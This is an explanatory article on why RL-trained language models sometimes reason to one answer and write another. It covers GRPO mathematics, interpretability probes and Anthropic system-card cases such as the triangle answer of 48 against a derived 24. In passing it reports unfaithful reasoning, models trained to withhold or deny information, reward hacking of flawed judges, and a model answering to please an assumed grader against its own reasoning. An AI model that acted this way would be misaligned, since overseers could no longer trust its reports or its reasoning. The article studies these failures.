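# When a language model's reasoning and its reward-trained answer disagree

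## The conflict and the places where it can be measured

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer usually follows from the reasoning, but sometimes the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another. Some of the clearest cases come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by making its sampled outputs more likely when they score well and less likely when they score badly.

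Anthropic described one such case in February 2026, in the system card (the report it publishes alongside a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. During training, the model repeatedly computed 24 as the answer to a problem about the area of a triangle, but kept writing 48. The correct answer was 24, but the answer stored for grading was 48, and training had rewarded the model for writing it.

### From tokens to an answer

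A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist examined in *interpreting GPT* (2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version turns each token into a list of 1,600 numbers, and each of its 48 layers modifies the list a little. The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state.

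After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the only tokens were "24", with a logit of 5, and "48", with a logit of 3, softmax would give 88% to "24" and 12% to "48". The software running the model then draws a token from this distribution (or takes the most probable one, called greedy decoding), adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

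The same loop produces written reasoning, the chain of thought a model writes before its final answer. The final answer is the part that a grader scores or a user sees as the result. On hard problems the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Reasoning helps because its tokens become input for everything that follows, but the original problem remains in the input too. When the model reaches the answer, its layers can draw on the last line of the reasoning or on the wording of the question, and nothing in the design forces these to lead to the same answer.

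### Imitation and reward

Before RL, developers usually train a model to imitate example responses by making each next token of the example more probable. In RL, the model instead samples several responses of its own to a problem, a scoring procedure rates each one, and training raises the probability of the responses that scored well. The score typically applies to the whole response, so training reinforces bad reasoning that ends in a lucky guess as strongly as a sound derivation.

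The two methods also differ in how often they reuse data. According to Lambert, imitation training typically goes over its data once or twice, while RL on checkable problems may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. This repetition gives the model time to turn a rare success into a reliable skill, but also many chances to memorise an answer.

For mathematics and code, the score can be a verifiable reward, which comes from checking the final answer against a stored label or a test. Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The model writes its result in a box, a short program extracts it, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise, "regardless of how the model arrived at it". For code, the check runs the model's program on known inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

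This kind of check is only as reliable as its label. If the stored answer to the triangle problem is 48, a response that derives 24 gets full marks for boxing 48 and none for boxing 24.

Essays and advice have no label to check against, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. It usually learns from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. In the standard design, it reads the prompt and the response and converts the hidden state at the last token into a single number, *r*. Training fits these numbers to the rule

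$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

so a response that scores two points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. The whole text feeds into the score. Tone, length and a favourite phrase can all earn reward, whereas a check on the box is indifferent to everything outside it.

(Some developers also train process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. These can penalise a bad step directly, which a check on the final answer can't do.)

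### Four places to read a conclusion

Researchers can look for a model's conclusion in four places. They can try to decode it from the hidden states, or take it from the written reasoning if the reasoning states one. They can also compare the probabilities of the candidate answers at the answer slot, the position just before the answer token, or read the final answer. A conflict exists when two of these readings point to different answers on the same problem.

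Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime (it isn't, since 7 × 13 = 91). Any two of the four readings can differ.

| Readings that disagree | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hidden states and written reasoning | A classifier applied to the hidden states gives "not prime"; the reasoning asserts that 7 does not divide 91 and concludes that 91 is prime. |
| Hidden states and answer slot | The classifier gives "not prime"; at the slot, "Yes" has a probability of 80%. |
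| Hidden states and final answer | The classifier gives "not prime"; the model writes "Yes". |
| Written reasoning and answer slot | The reasoning ends with "91 = 7 × 13, so it is not prime"; at the slot, "Yes" has a probability of 70%. |
| Written reasoning and final answer | The reasoning ends the same way; the model writes "Yes". |
| Answer slot and final answer | "No" has a probability of 90% at the slot; the random draw lands on "Yes". |

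The literature has several names for these gaps. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "CoT unfaithfulness" (CoT means chain of thought) when internal computation and written reasoning diverge, and "think–answer mismatch" when the output contradicts the reasoning. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) calls this mismatch "reasoning-answer inconsistency". *CLARity* (2025), which deals with multiple-choice questions, uses the narrower term "dissociated answer" when the reasoning explicitly settles on one option but the output gives an unrelated one. The triangle case looks most like a dissociated answer.

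A hidden state also belongs to a particular layer and token, so it makes little sense to ask what "the hidden states" contain without saying which ones. In the triangle problem, for example, Anthropic found signs of 48 in the model's internal activity over the problem statement, before the reasoning had reached 24.

### Mistakes, deception and chance

A model can answer wrongly without any conflict between its reasoning and its answer. If it makes a multiplication error in its reasoning, gets 48 and answers 48, the answer follows from the reasoning and both are wrong. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that intervenes on a model's reasoning and tests whether the answer follows, classes such outputs as faithful but incorrect. It also recognizes correct answers that do not follow from the reasoning, as when a model makes an error in its reasoning and corrects it in the answer without saying so. Accuracy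 is therefore a poor measure of how often reasoning and answer disagree.

A gap counts as deception only if the model produces the false answer because of what a reader will come to believe. The triangle transcript is poor evidence for that, since the model complains about the wrong number in the text itself ("I keep writing 48 by accident"). *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) examines some models that were trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and others that were trained to deny having information about the user's gender that shaped their responses. The internals of these models also hold information that the answer lacks, but the models were trained to withhold it. The measured gap can look the same in both situations, so telling them apart requires knowing something about its cause.

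A single stray 48 might also be chance, since a token with a probability of 5% turns up about one time in twenty. Five independent draws at 5% would all give 48 only about once in three million attempts, so repetition makes chance less plausible. However, the draws aren't independent, because each 48 is input for the next one, and GPT-style models are known for falling into loops of exact repetition. It is safer to sample many fresh continuations from the same point, or to read the probabilities at the answer slot directly.

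### Tools for reading hidden states

Anyone can read the reasoning and the final answer, and measuring the answer slot requires only access to the model's output probabilities. Hidden states are lists of numbers, so researchers need tools to extract a conclusion from them.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the correct answer, from hidden states. Researchers fit it on problems where they know the fact and test it on problems left out of the training data.

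The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and converts it to token scores the way the model normally does after its last layer. This shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that these early predictions often come close to the final output well before the last layer, but also warned that the lens shows only part of what the hidden states contain.

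A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the labels are interpretations.

An attribution graph traces which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular output token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) build these graphs from an interpretable stand-in for the model, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, and the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

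An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain language. On the secret-word models, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internals. An oracle's fluent answers can mislead, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that an oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

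### Defining what the model computed

In the triangle problem, the model computed both 24 and 48. The attribution graph traced the 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model processed the problem statement, so recalling 48 was also part of the model's computation. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 4.6 about such episodes, it said that "the model's own computation is being overridden by something external to its reasoning", but the phrase "the model's own computation" applies to the 48 as well as the 24.

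Asking the model how it got its answer isn't a reliable way to find out either. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model for its method, it described the schoolbook procedure of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

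Models normally use several pathways at once. In the Dallas example, a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" ran alongside the two-step route through Texas. A number can also be present inside the model without being its conclusion. Given (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing "9" while also feeding the computation that led to 27. A tool that found the 9 would have found something real, but it would be wrong to report 9 as the answer the model had reached.

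So any claim about what a model computed needs a definition that specifies a measurement. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, offer one for yes-or-no questions. A model "knows" the verdict at a given layer to the degree that a linear probe can predict the correct verdict from the hidden states there. It "expresses" the verdict to the degree that its written answer predicts the correct verdict. They measure both by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

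In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, checked 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES to every one, so its written answers scored 0.5. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.96. At the answer slot, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO scored 0.89. This margin was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was always above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, so greedy decoding always produced YES. Moving the cut-off from zero to a single fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

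Villuri and colleagues call this miscalibration, because the verdict reaches the answer slot but a badly placed threshold keeps it from determining the answer. They use "concealment" only when the verdict can be detected with a probe but not from the slot's margin. When it can't be detected either way, they report absence, as they did when the same model had to track an ant's position over four to six moves on a grid (0.58 for the probe, 0.54 for the margin).

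This definition requires many trials with known answers, so researchers can't use it to determine what a model "knew" in a single transcript. In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin and the written answer agreed on every trial, and the researchers found the lost information only by comparing trials with each other.

A gap of this kind does not have to come from RL. The 0.6B base model, before instruction tuning or any later training, already answered YES nearly every time, with a margin 2.6 standard deviations too high. The 4B base model from the same family had almost no such offset. Attributing a gap to reward therefore requires the same measurement from before the reward was applied.

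## How rewarding final answers can create a conflicting habit

RL on final answers can produce a model that reasons its way to 24 but gives 48 as its answer. The formula for the training update shows how this can happen and why the outcome depends on details that the reward doesn't measure.

### The update

RL adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to raise the average reward of the responses it samples. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model writes response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *R*(*y*) be the reward for *y*. The average reward is

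$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The gradient of *J* is the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest. Only π depends on θ, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so developers can estimate it by sampling a few. Each sampled response moves the parameters in the direction that makes that response more probable, in proportion to its reward.

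Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change this average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the extra terms cancel. But it does make the estimate less noisy. The reward after this subtraction is called the advantage, and it is positive for responses that scored above the subtracted number and negative for those that scored below it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the comparison level from a group of responses to the same prompt. For response *i* in the group,

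$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Leaving out some refinements, the update is

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Here *y* with the subscript *i,t* is token *t* of response *i*, which the model predicts from the prompt and the tokens before it. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. *SAEPO* (2026) points out that this standard method does not distinguish what individual tokens contributed, and proposes token-specific advantages instead.

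The formula doesn't compare the reasoning with the answer, so when the label is 48, a model that derives 24 but answers 48 gets the same reward as one that derives 48 and answers 48.

### Eight responses to one problem

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to the triangle problem while the label is wrongly set to 48. Seven responses end in 24 and one ends in 48. The rewards are seven 0s and a 1, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The response that ends in 48 gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38.

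What this teaches the model depends on how the odd response got to 48. Say it computed 24 like the others and then wrote 48 by chance. If all eight responses share the same reasoning word for word, the update has no effect on that reasoning, because the eight advantages add up to zero and the pushes on the shared tokens cancel. What remains is a push on the answer alone, up for 48 and down for 24. (Real responses won't match word for word, but the more alike they are, the more of the push lands on the answer.)

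Alternatively, the odd response may not have halved base times height, giving twice the triangle's actual area. Its reasoning then differs from that of the other seven, and the update strengthens both the mistake and the answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare rewarded answers extra weight. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed that when a fraction *p* of responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are

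$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \;\text{ for a rewarded response}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \;\text{ for the others}$$

At *p* = 1/2 these are +1 and −1. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a single 48 would get +7.9. According to a derivation in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the expected update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √*p*, which is about ten times as strong as the plain method's gradient of *p* when *p* is 1%. This helps the model learn from its few successes on a hard problem if the label is correct, but it gives the same boost to a lucky match with a wrong label.

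### The case that answer rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that answer rewards improve reasoning, even though no one checks the reasoning. The conflicting habit described above doesn't mean that these rewards usually damage reasoning.

Their argument needs three assumptions. The group has to be large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable, and it has to contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses. The third, which they call the Logic Prior, is that correct reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Write α for the probability of a correct answer after correct reasoning and β for the probability after incorrect reasoning, so that α > β. If the model reasons correctly with probability *p*<sub>c</sub>,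 the mean reward is *p*<sub>c</sub>α + (1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>)β. Subtracting this from α and from β, and dividing by the standard deviation σ, gives the expected advantages:

$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model reasons correctly in 60% of its responses (*p*<sub>c</sub> = 0.6), and reaches the right answer 90% of the time when its reasoning is correct (α = 0.9) and 20% of the time when it isn't (β = 0.2). Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of +0.58 and incorrect reasoning gets −0.87, so each update should make correct reasoning more common. Wen and colleagues note that this can fail if the model starts out with biases or false beliefs that happen to produce right answers.

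Wen and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-32B and on DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL on 17,000 mathematics problems. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts gets the right answer. The original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K, and even overtook it, as *K* grew. They suspected that lucky guesses explained this, so they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is correct too. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every *K* up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its advantage was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

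A smaller language model judged the reasoning, checking each response three times. The researchers inspected some of its judgments by hand, but the result still depends on how well the smaller model spots errors.

Their own training run also shows when GRPO stops encouraging good reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time, yet for the median question, about 30% of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. When every response in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are zero, so GRPO no longer favors the responses with better reasoning.

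In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. To measure how much its final answer depended on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at each token and recorded how much the probability of that answer changed. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the tasks. On 17, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

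The theorem and this experiment are compatible. If the model's answer to a given prompt doesn't depend on its reasoning, α equals β and both expected advantages are zero, so answer rewards don't push the reasoning in either direction.

### A wrong label reverses the argument

Wen and colleagues assume that the reward goes to correct answers. The next step, which is not in their paper, extends their proof to the case where the label is wrong.

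If the label is 48, α and β become the probabilities of writing 48 after correct and incorrect reasoning. Correct reasoning leads to 24, so it rarely earns a reward, while incorrect reasoning sometimes leads to 48. Now α < β, so both expected advantages change sign, and the same mechanism that improved the reasoning makes it worse. With *p*<sub>c</sub> = 0.9, α = 0.02 and β = 0.3, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of −0.13 and incorrect reasoning gets +1.18.

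*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related reversal. It defines *J* (not the average reward above) as the rate at which a checker accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. In the paper's model of GRPO, correct responses take over when *J* is positive, and incorrect ones when it is negative. On the triangle problem, the checker accepts some incorrect responses and no correct ones, so *J* is negative.

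A training set can have a positive *J* overall and still contain many such problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of coding problems, are wrong. Average accuracy may keep rising while a model learns the wrong answer to each mislabelled problem.

But the reversal produces a conflict only if the model earns the reward by keeping the reasoning that leads to 24 and changing just the answer. A model whose reasoning had deteriorated might also earn the reward by deriving 48 and writing 48, but then its reasoning and answer would agree.

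### Two routes to an answer

A toy model shows how that could happen. Suppose that at the answer slot, the reasoning adds 5 to the logit for "24", a habit adds *h* to the logit for "48", and no other answer is possible. Softmax then gives

$$P(48) = \frac{1}{1+e^{5-h}}$$

With no habit, the model writes 48 0.7% of the time. At *h* = 5 it writes each answer half the time, and at *h* = 6 it writes 48 in 73% of responses. The reasoning's contribution to "24" does not change as *h* increases.

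The change can also look sudden. If training affects only *h* and the groups are large, *h* grows at a rate proportional to √(*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the current probability of 48. So *P* takes about twelve times as long to rise from 0.7% to 50% as from 50% to 73%.

The habit can start only once the model answers 48 and is rewarded for it. If the probability of a 48 is 0.7%, about one in twenty groups of eight answers contains one. A single pass over the data would probably not produce such a group, but 300 passes would produce about 16 even if the probability never rose, and each rewarded 48 raises it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a related feedback loop, in which wrong answers that pass the check contribute more to each update as they become more common.

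Repetition can also tie the habit to the wording of one problem. A general tendency to write 48 would lose reward on nearly every other problem, where the label is different, so training favours changes that make "48" more likely only when this problem is in the input. The problem's wording is a reliable cue because it is the same on every pass, while the reasoning varies from sample to sample. With enough passes, *h* can become a memorised answer that is large for this exact wording and close to zero elsewhere. Paraphrasing the problem or changing its numbers would test for this.

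### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers often add a cost for drifting away from the starting model. The usual cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the model's responses, where π<sub>ref</sub> gives their probabilities under a fixed reference model, usually the one from before RL. Training then maximises reward minus λ times this divergence. (Papers usually write β for the weight λ.)

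The penalty discourages text to which the reference model assigns very low probability. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), reward maximisation without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward. The penalty should be good at preventing, for example, a drift into gibberish that happens to score well.

Changing one answer is much cheaper. The best possible model under the penalty has a known form, which Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give as

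$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

In the toy model, a reward of 1 for writing 48 therefore makes *h* equal to 1/λ. With λ = 0.2 that is 5, enough for an even split. *DeepSeekMath* set its KL weight to 0.04, which would make *h* equal to 25 and leave almost no chance of a 24. Seen as a trade, raising 48 from 0.7% to 73% earns 0.72 in average reward and costs 0.12 in penalty. (The figures don't transfer exactly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards. By Mroueh's formula the rescaling at least doubles the gain in logits for a given weight.)

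More fundamentally, the penalty contains no information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the checker's verdicts and the model itself can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. Their proof concerns checkers that accept wrong answers. A wrong label also rejects the right answer, but in both cases the missing information is which answers are correct.

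Experiments that used a flawed judge instead of a label support the same conclusion. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as no KL penalty, and found similar exploitation of the judge at every setting. Some developers omit the penalty, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

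### Four accounts of the conflict

In the toy model, the final answer depends only on the difference between the two contributions. A model with contributions of 5 for "24" and 6 for "48" writes 48 exactly as often as one with −1 and 0. In the first model, a strong habit outweighs intact reasoning, while in the second the reasoning itself now favours 48. Researchers can't distinguish the two by counting final answers, so they can agree on how a model behaves and still disagree about what RL did to it.

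According to the override account, RL adds an output habit but leaves the model's underlying computation intact. The best theoretical support for this comes from the eight-response example. When responses share their reasoning and differ only in the answer, the updates to the reasoning cancel, so only the answer is affected. Claude Opus 4.6's remark that something external was overriding its computation also fits, though it is weak evidence about the mechanism. If this account is correct, the component that produces 48 should be absent before RL, and switching it off after RL should restore 24 to about its original probability without retraining.

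The selection account says that RL mainly strengthens a model's existing routes to an answer, because it can reinforce only what the model already samples. These routes may include recall or a common mistake such as forgetting to halve. This account has the most explicit support in the literature, although mainly for correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* found that RL improved majority votes over *K* attempts but not Pass@K, and concluded that RL seemed to be promoting correct responses the model could already give. According to Wen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) went further and hypothesised that all the correct reasoning paths are present before RL. Rad and colleagues also say that RL reweights existing paths, and in their model the correct path with the highest starting probability eventually crowds out the other correct ones.

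If the selection explanation also holds for wrong labels, the starting model's rare 48s should come from the same internal route that dominates after training. Researchers should also be able to predict from the starting model which wrong labels it will readily learn. A common mistake would be easier to reinforce than an arbitrary number that no existing route produces.

On the rewriting account, RL changes the computation itself until no separate correct conclusion remains. The reversed theorem is the main reason to take this seriously, since a wrong label penalises correct reasoning on every pass. Wen and colleagues make an optimistic version of the claim, that RL on correct labels fundamentally changes a model's reasoning. If the rewriting account is right about the triangle problem, a probe that could read 24 from the hidden states before RL would find nothing afterwards, even if researchers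 refitted it to the trained model. If the model has learned to skip the halving step, it should also make the mistake on triangles with other numbers, whereas a habit tied to one wording would not spread to them.

The measurement account attributes the conflict to the probe, judge or scoring rule used to find it. These tools fail often enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that automatic checkers had rejected. It found that 38.5% were correct, often written in an unexpected format or notation. In another study they review, 16.4% of the labels that researchers had deliberately made wrong turned out to be right. Wen and colleagues also criticize Pass@K as a measure, because they think lucky guesses made the original model look better at reasoning than it was.

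If this account is right, the gap should shrink or vanish when researchers change how they measure it without changing the model. That is hard to believe for the triangle transcript, where anyone can read both numbers, but much more plausible for a conclusion that only a probe can find.

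## Reports from Claude training runs of computing one answer and writing another

The details of the triangle transcript complicate the summary that the model computed 24 and wrote 48. Anthropic printed an excerpt with seven cuts.

### The triangle transcript line by line

The excerpt opens near the end of the algebra, where the model has reached −½*S* = −12 for the area *S*. The next line of the working gives *S* = 48, with a tick and a comment that this is interesting. The model then writes out the multiplication, (−12)(−2), gets 24 and confirms it. The line after that gives the final answer as 48 cm².

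The rest of the excerpt is mostly failed corrections. The model writes a complaint that it keeps giving 48, then gives 48 again. It apologises, repeats 48, then writes "NO" and gives 24. It repeats 24 in capitals, blames a demon, and proposes to accept 48 and move on. After one more reversal, it writes that it will type 48 because its fingers are possessed. The final response derives *S* = 24 from the same equation but puts 48 in the box.

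The excerpt contains 24 six times and 48 fourteen times. The model completes the phrase "The answer is" with 24 twice, so it can write that number even there. This looks like a strong but not absolute bias toward 48, as would happen if two competing processes favored different answers and random sampling determined which one appeared each time. Both times the model spells out the multiplication, it gets 24.

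The boxed 48 is the graded answer, but it is weak evidence of a habit. The model had already written its decision to type 48, so it would box 48 even if it were only staying consistent with its own text. The 48 in the algebra is better evidence because no such decision comes before it in the excerpt.

Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with incorrect labels. It attributes this to training that rewarded the wrong label, leaving the model with a stored answer that conflicted with correct reasoning. It saw no distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use and expects little of it outside training. That makes sense if the habit depends on the wording of particular training problems, which users rarely enter.

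### Tracing the 48 to the problem statement

Anthropic's researchers traced the 48 to the "say 48" feature. They also gave an activation oracle the model's hidden state at one token of the problem statement, and it produced descriptions like "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48."

Both readings come from the problem statement, before the model had written any reasoning. The 48 therefore can't have originated in an algebra mistake or in the model's own repeated complaints, although the complaints may have strengthened it later. Anthropic concluded that the model had memorised an incorrect answer, and it is hard to think of a better explanation for this transcript.

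The evidence doesn't show where the feature came from. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing "say 48" to see whether the model then writes 24 in the box, or looking for the feature in a snapshot from before RL. If the starting model sometimes failed to halve, the wrong label may only have strengthened that mistake, as the selection account predicts.

### Recognised problems in Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published three months before the triangle transcript, describes a less conspicuous version of this behaviour. On roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions used in training, the model's reasoning was unfaithful or deceptive. Typically, the model settled confidently on one answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one. Anthropic thinks the model most likely recognised the question and gave the correct answer, even though its reasoning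 had reached a different one.

If so, recognition usually increases reward. On a correctly labelled problem, a model that ignores its own faulty derivation and recalls the answer earns full reward, and its accuracy goes up. The same habit becomes visible when the label is wrong, because the recalled answer is then the wrong one.

One example is a problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition, about random subsets of the 15 divisors of 2025. It asks for *m* + *n*, where *m*/*n* is the probability, in lowest terms, that a subset's least common multiple is 2025. The model correctly counted 27,904 such subsets out of 32,768. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which the count had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. The model wrote out the sum of these two numbers, which is 60,671, but gave its value as 237.

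The correct answer is 237, since 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128. Anthropic reads the jump as a sign of memorisation, and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers in the training data despite its filters. So a model can memorise an answer from text it has learned to imitate, without any reward for giving it. (The working was also only one step from the right result, so the model might have completed the calculation correctly without writing it down. The transcript can't rule that out.)

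Much more rarely, Opus 4.5 commented on the switch. In one transcript from a partly trained snapshot, the model reasons about an ambiguous visual question with lettered options. It writes that its answer is F, "as in FOXTROT", but follows this with "FINAL ANSWER: E". It spells out that F is the sixth letter of the alphabet, then writes E again. Eventually it stops correcting the letter and writes that it believes the answer is E, which was the expected answer. The response then briefly argues for E, so someone who saw only the response would not know that the model had chosen F in its reasoning.

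### Variable names in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic changed both its description and its explanation of thrashing for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, it had described thrashing as oscillation between two candidate answers, which could include ordinary indecision. For Mythos Preview, it says the model intends to say one word, outputs another, recognises the mistake and repeatedly fails to correct it. This description is more precise, but a reader has to infer the intention from what the model writes about its own mistakes.

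Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts and was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. The model usually recovers and gives the user the correct response, but occasionally it gives up and returns an empty answer, such as an empty list.

In one example described on the web page *Answer Thrashing*, the model keeps writing "81.0 mW" when the answer should be 405 or 810 mW. In another, it tries to write the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but produces "UseFieldNameByDefault".

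In both examples, the wrong string starts the same way as the right one. "81.0" and "810" share their first two digits, and both names begin with "Use". A model writes one token at a time, so it can begin the intended string and then may continue with a more familiar one. This would explain why resolving to write the right name doesn't help much, since the model still has to choose correctly at the token where the strings first differ.

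Anthropic no longer attributes all thrashing to incorrect labels, because nobody stores a variable name as the label for a problem. It suggests that the broader cause is memorisation of sequences in general, not only answers.

| Model | Its reasoning supported | It wrote | Source of the written string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60,671, after a slip | 237 | Probably memorised; correct |
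| Claude Opus 4.5 | F | E | The expected answer to an ambiguous question |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 48 | A wrong label |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 405 or 810 mW | 81.0 mW | Possibly a memorised sequence |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UseDefaultIfEmpty | UseFieldNameByDefault | Possibly a memorised sequence |

The revised explanation is compatible with RL, but no longer gives a particular reason to suspect it. Methods like GRPO give every token in a successful response the same credit, so they reinforce a variable name that recurs in successful programs, whether or not it contributed to the success. But a model can also learn a common name by imitating code, long before RL. To distinguish these two causes, researchers would have to measure the probability of "UseFieldNameByDefault" at the same point in the text before and after RL.

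### Indecision and guesses about graders

Later Claude models produced transcripts that look similar but have different causes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes one in which the model can't decide whether its code should treat ".local" addresses the way it treats "localhost". It declares its choice final, reverses it, swears, and declares it final again. Each time, the model writes the answer it means and then changes its mind, whereas in the triangle transcript the model rejects the 48 as soon as it has written it.

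Anthropic tracked this sort of sustained uncertainty, along with outbursts of frustration, by sampling 2,000 transcripts at regular intervals. Both had also occurred in Claude Opus 4.7. In Opus 4.8, they were more common early in training than at the end. No training intervention penalised the model for expressing them, so Anthropic believes the uncertainty and frustration themselves decreased.

Opus 4.8 also sometimes gave an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong, because of assumptions about how a grader would score the answer. This and other forms of speculation about graders together occurred in roughly 0.1% of training episodes. The mismatch looks the same as in the triangle case, but here the model gives a reason for it. A wrong label could also produce this behaviour if the model guessed that the grader expected 48.

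The triangle excerpt contains no such guess. The model may still have made one without writing it, since Anthropic found preliminary signs that Opus 4.8 sometimes represents graders internally without mentioning them. But a model answering to satisfy a grader would have little reason to keep apologising for its answer, and the "say 48" feature is a simpler explanation.

Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A model can overstate its confidence this way without having a second answer, let alone one that training has rewarded.

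### The seahorse emoji

The closest parallel from outside Anthropic's training runs is how models respond to questions about a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. GPT-5, Claude and other models answer that it does, as Theia Vogel discusses in a post quoted by *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*. Vogel suggests that they may have learned this from the many people who believe it, or generalised from other sea animals that have emojis. When a user asked for the emoji, GPT-5 produced a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp, a horse and a jellyfish, rejecting each one and saying the next would be right.

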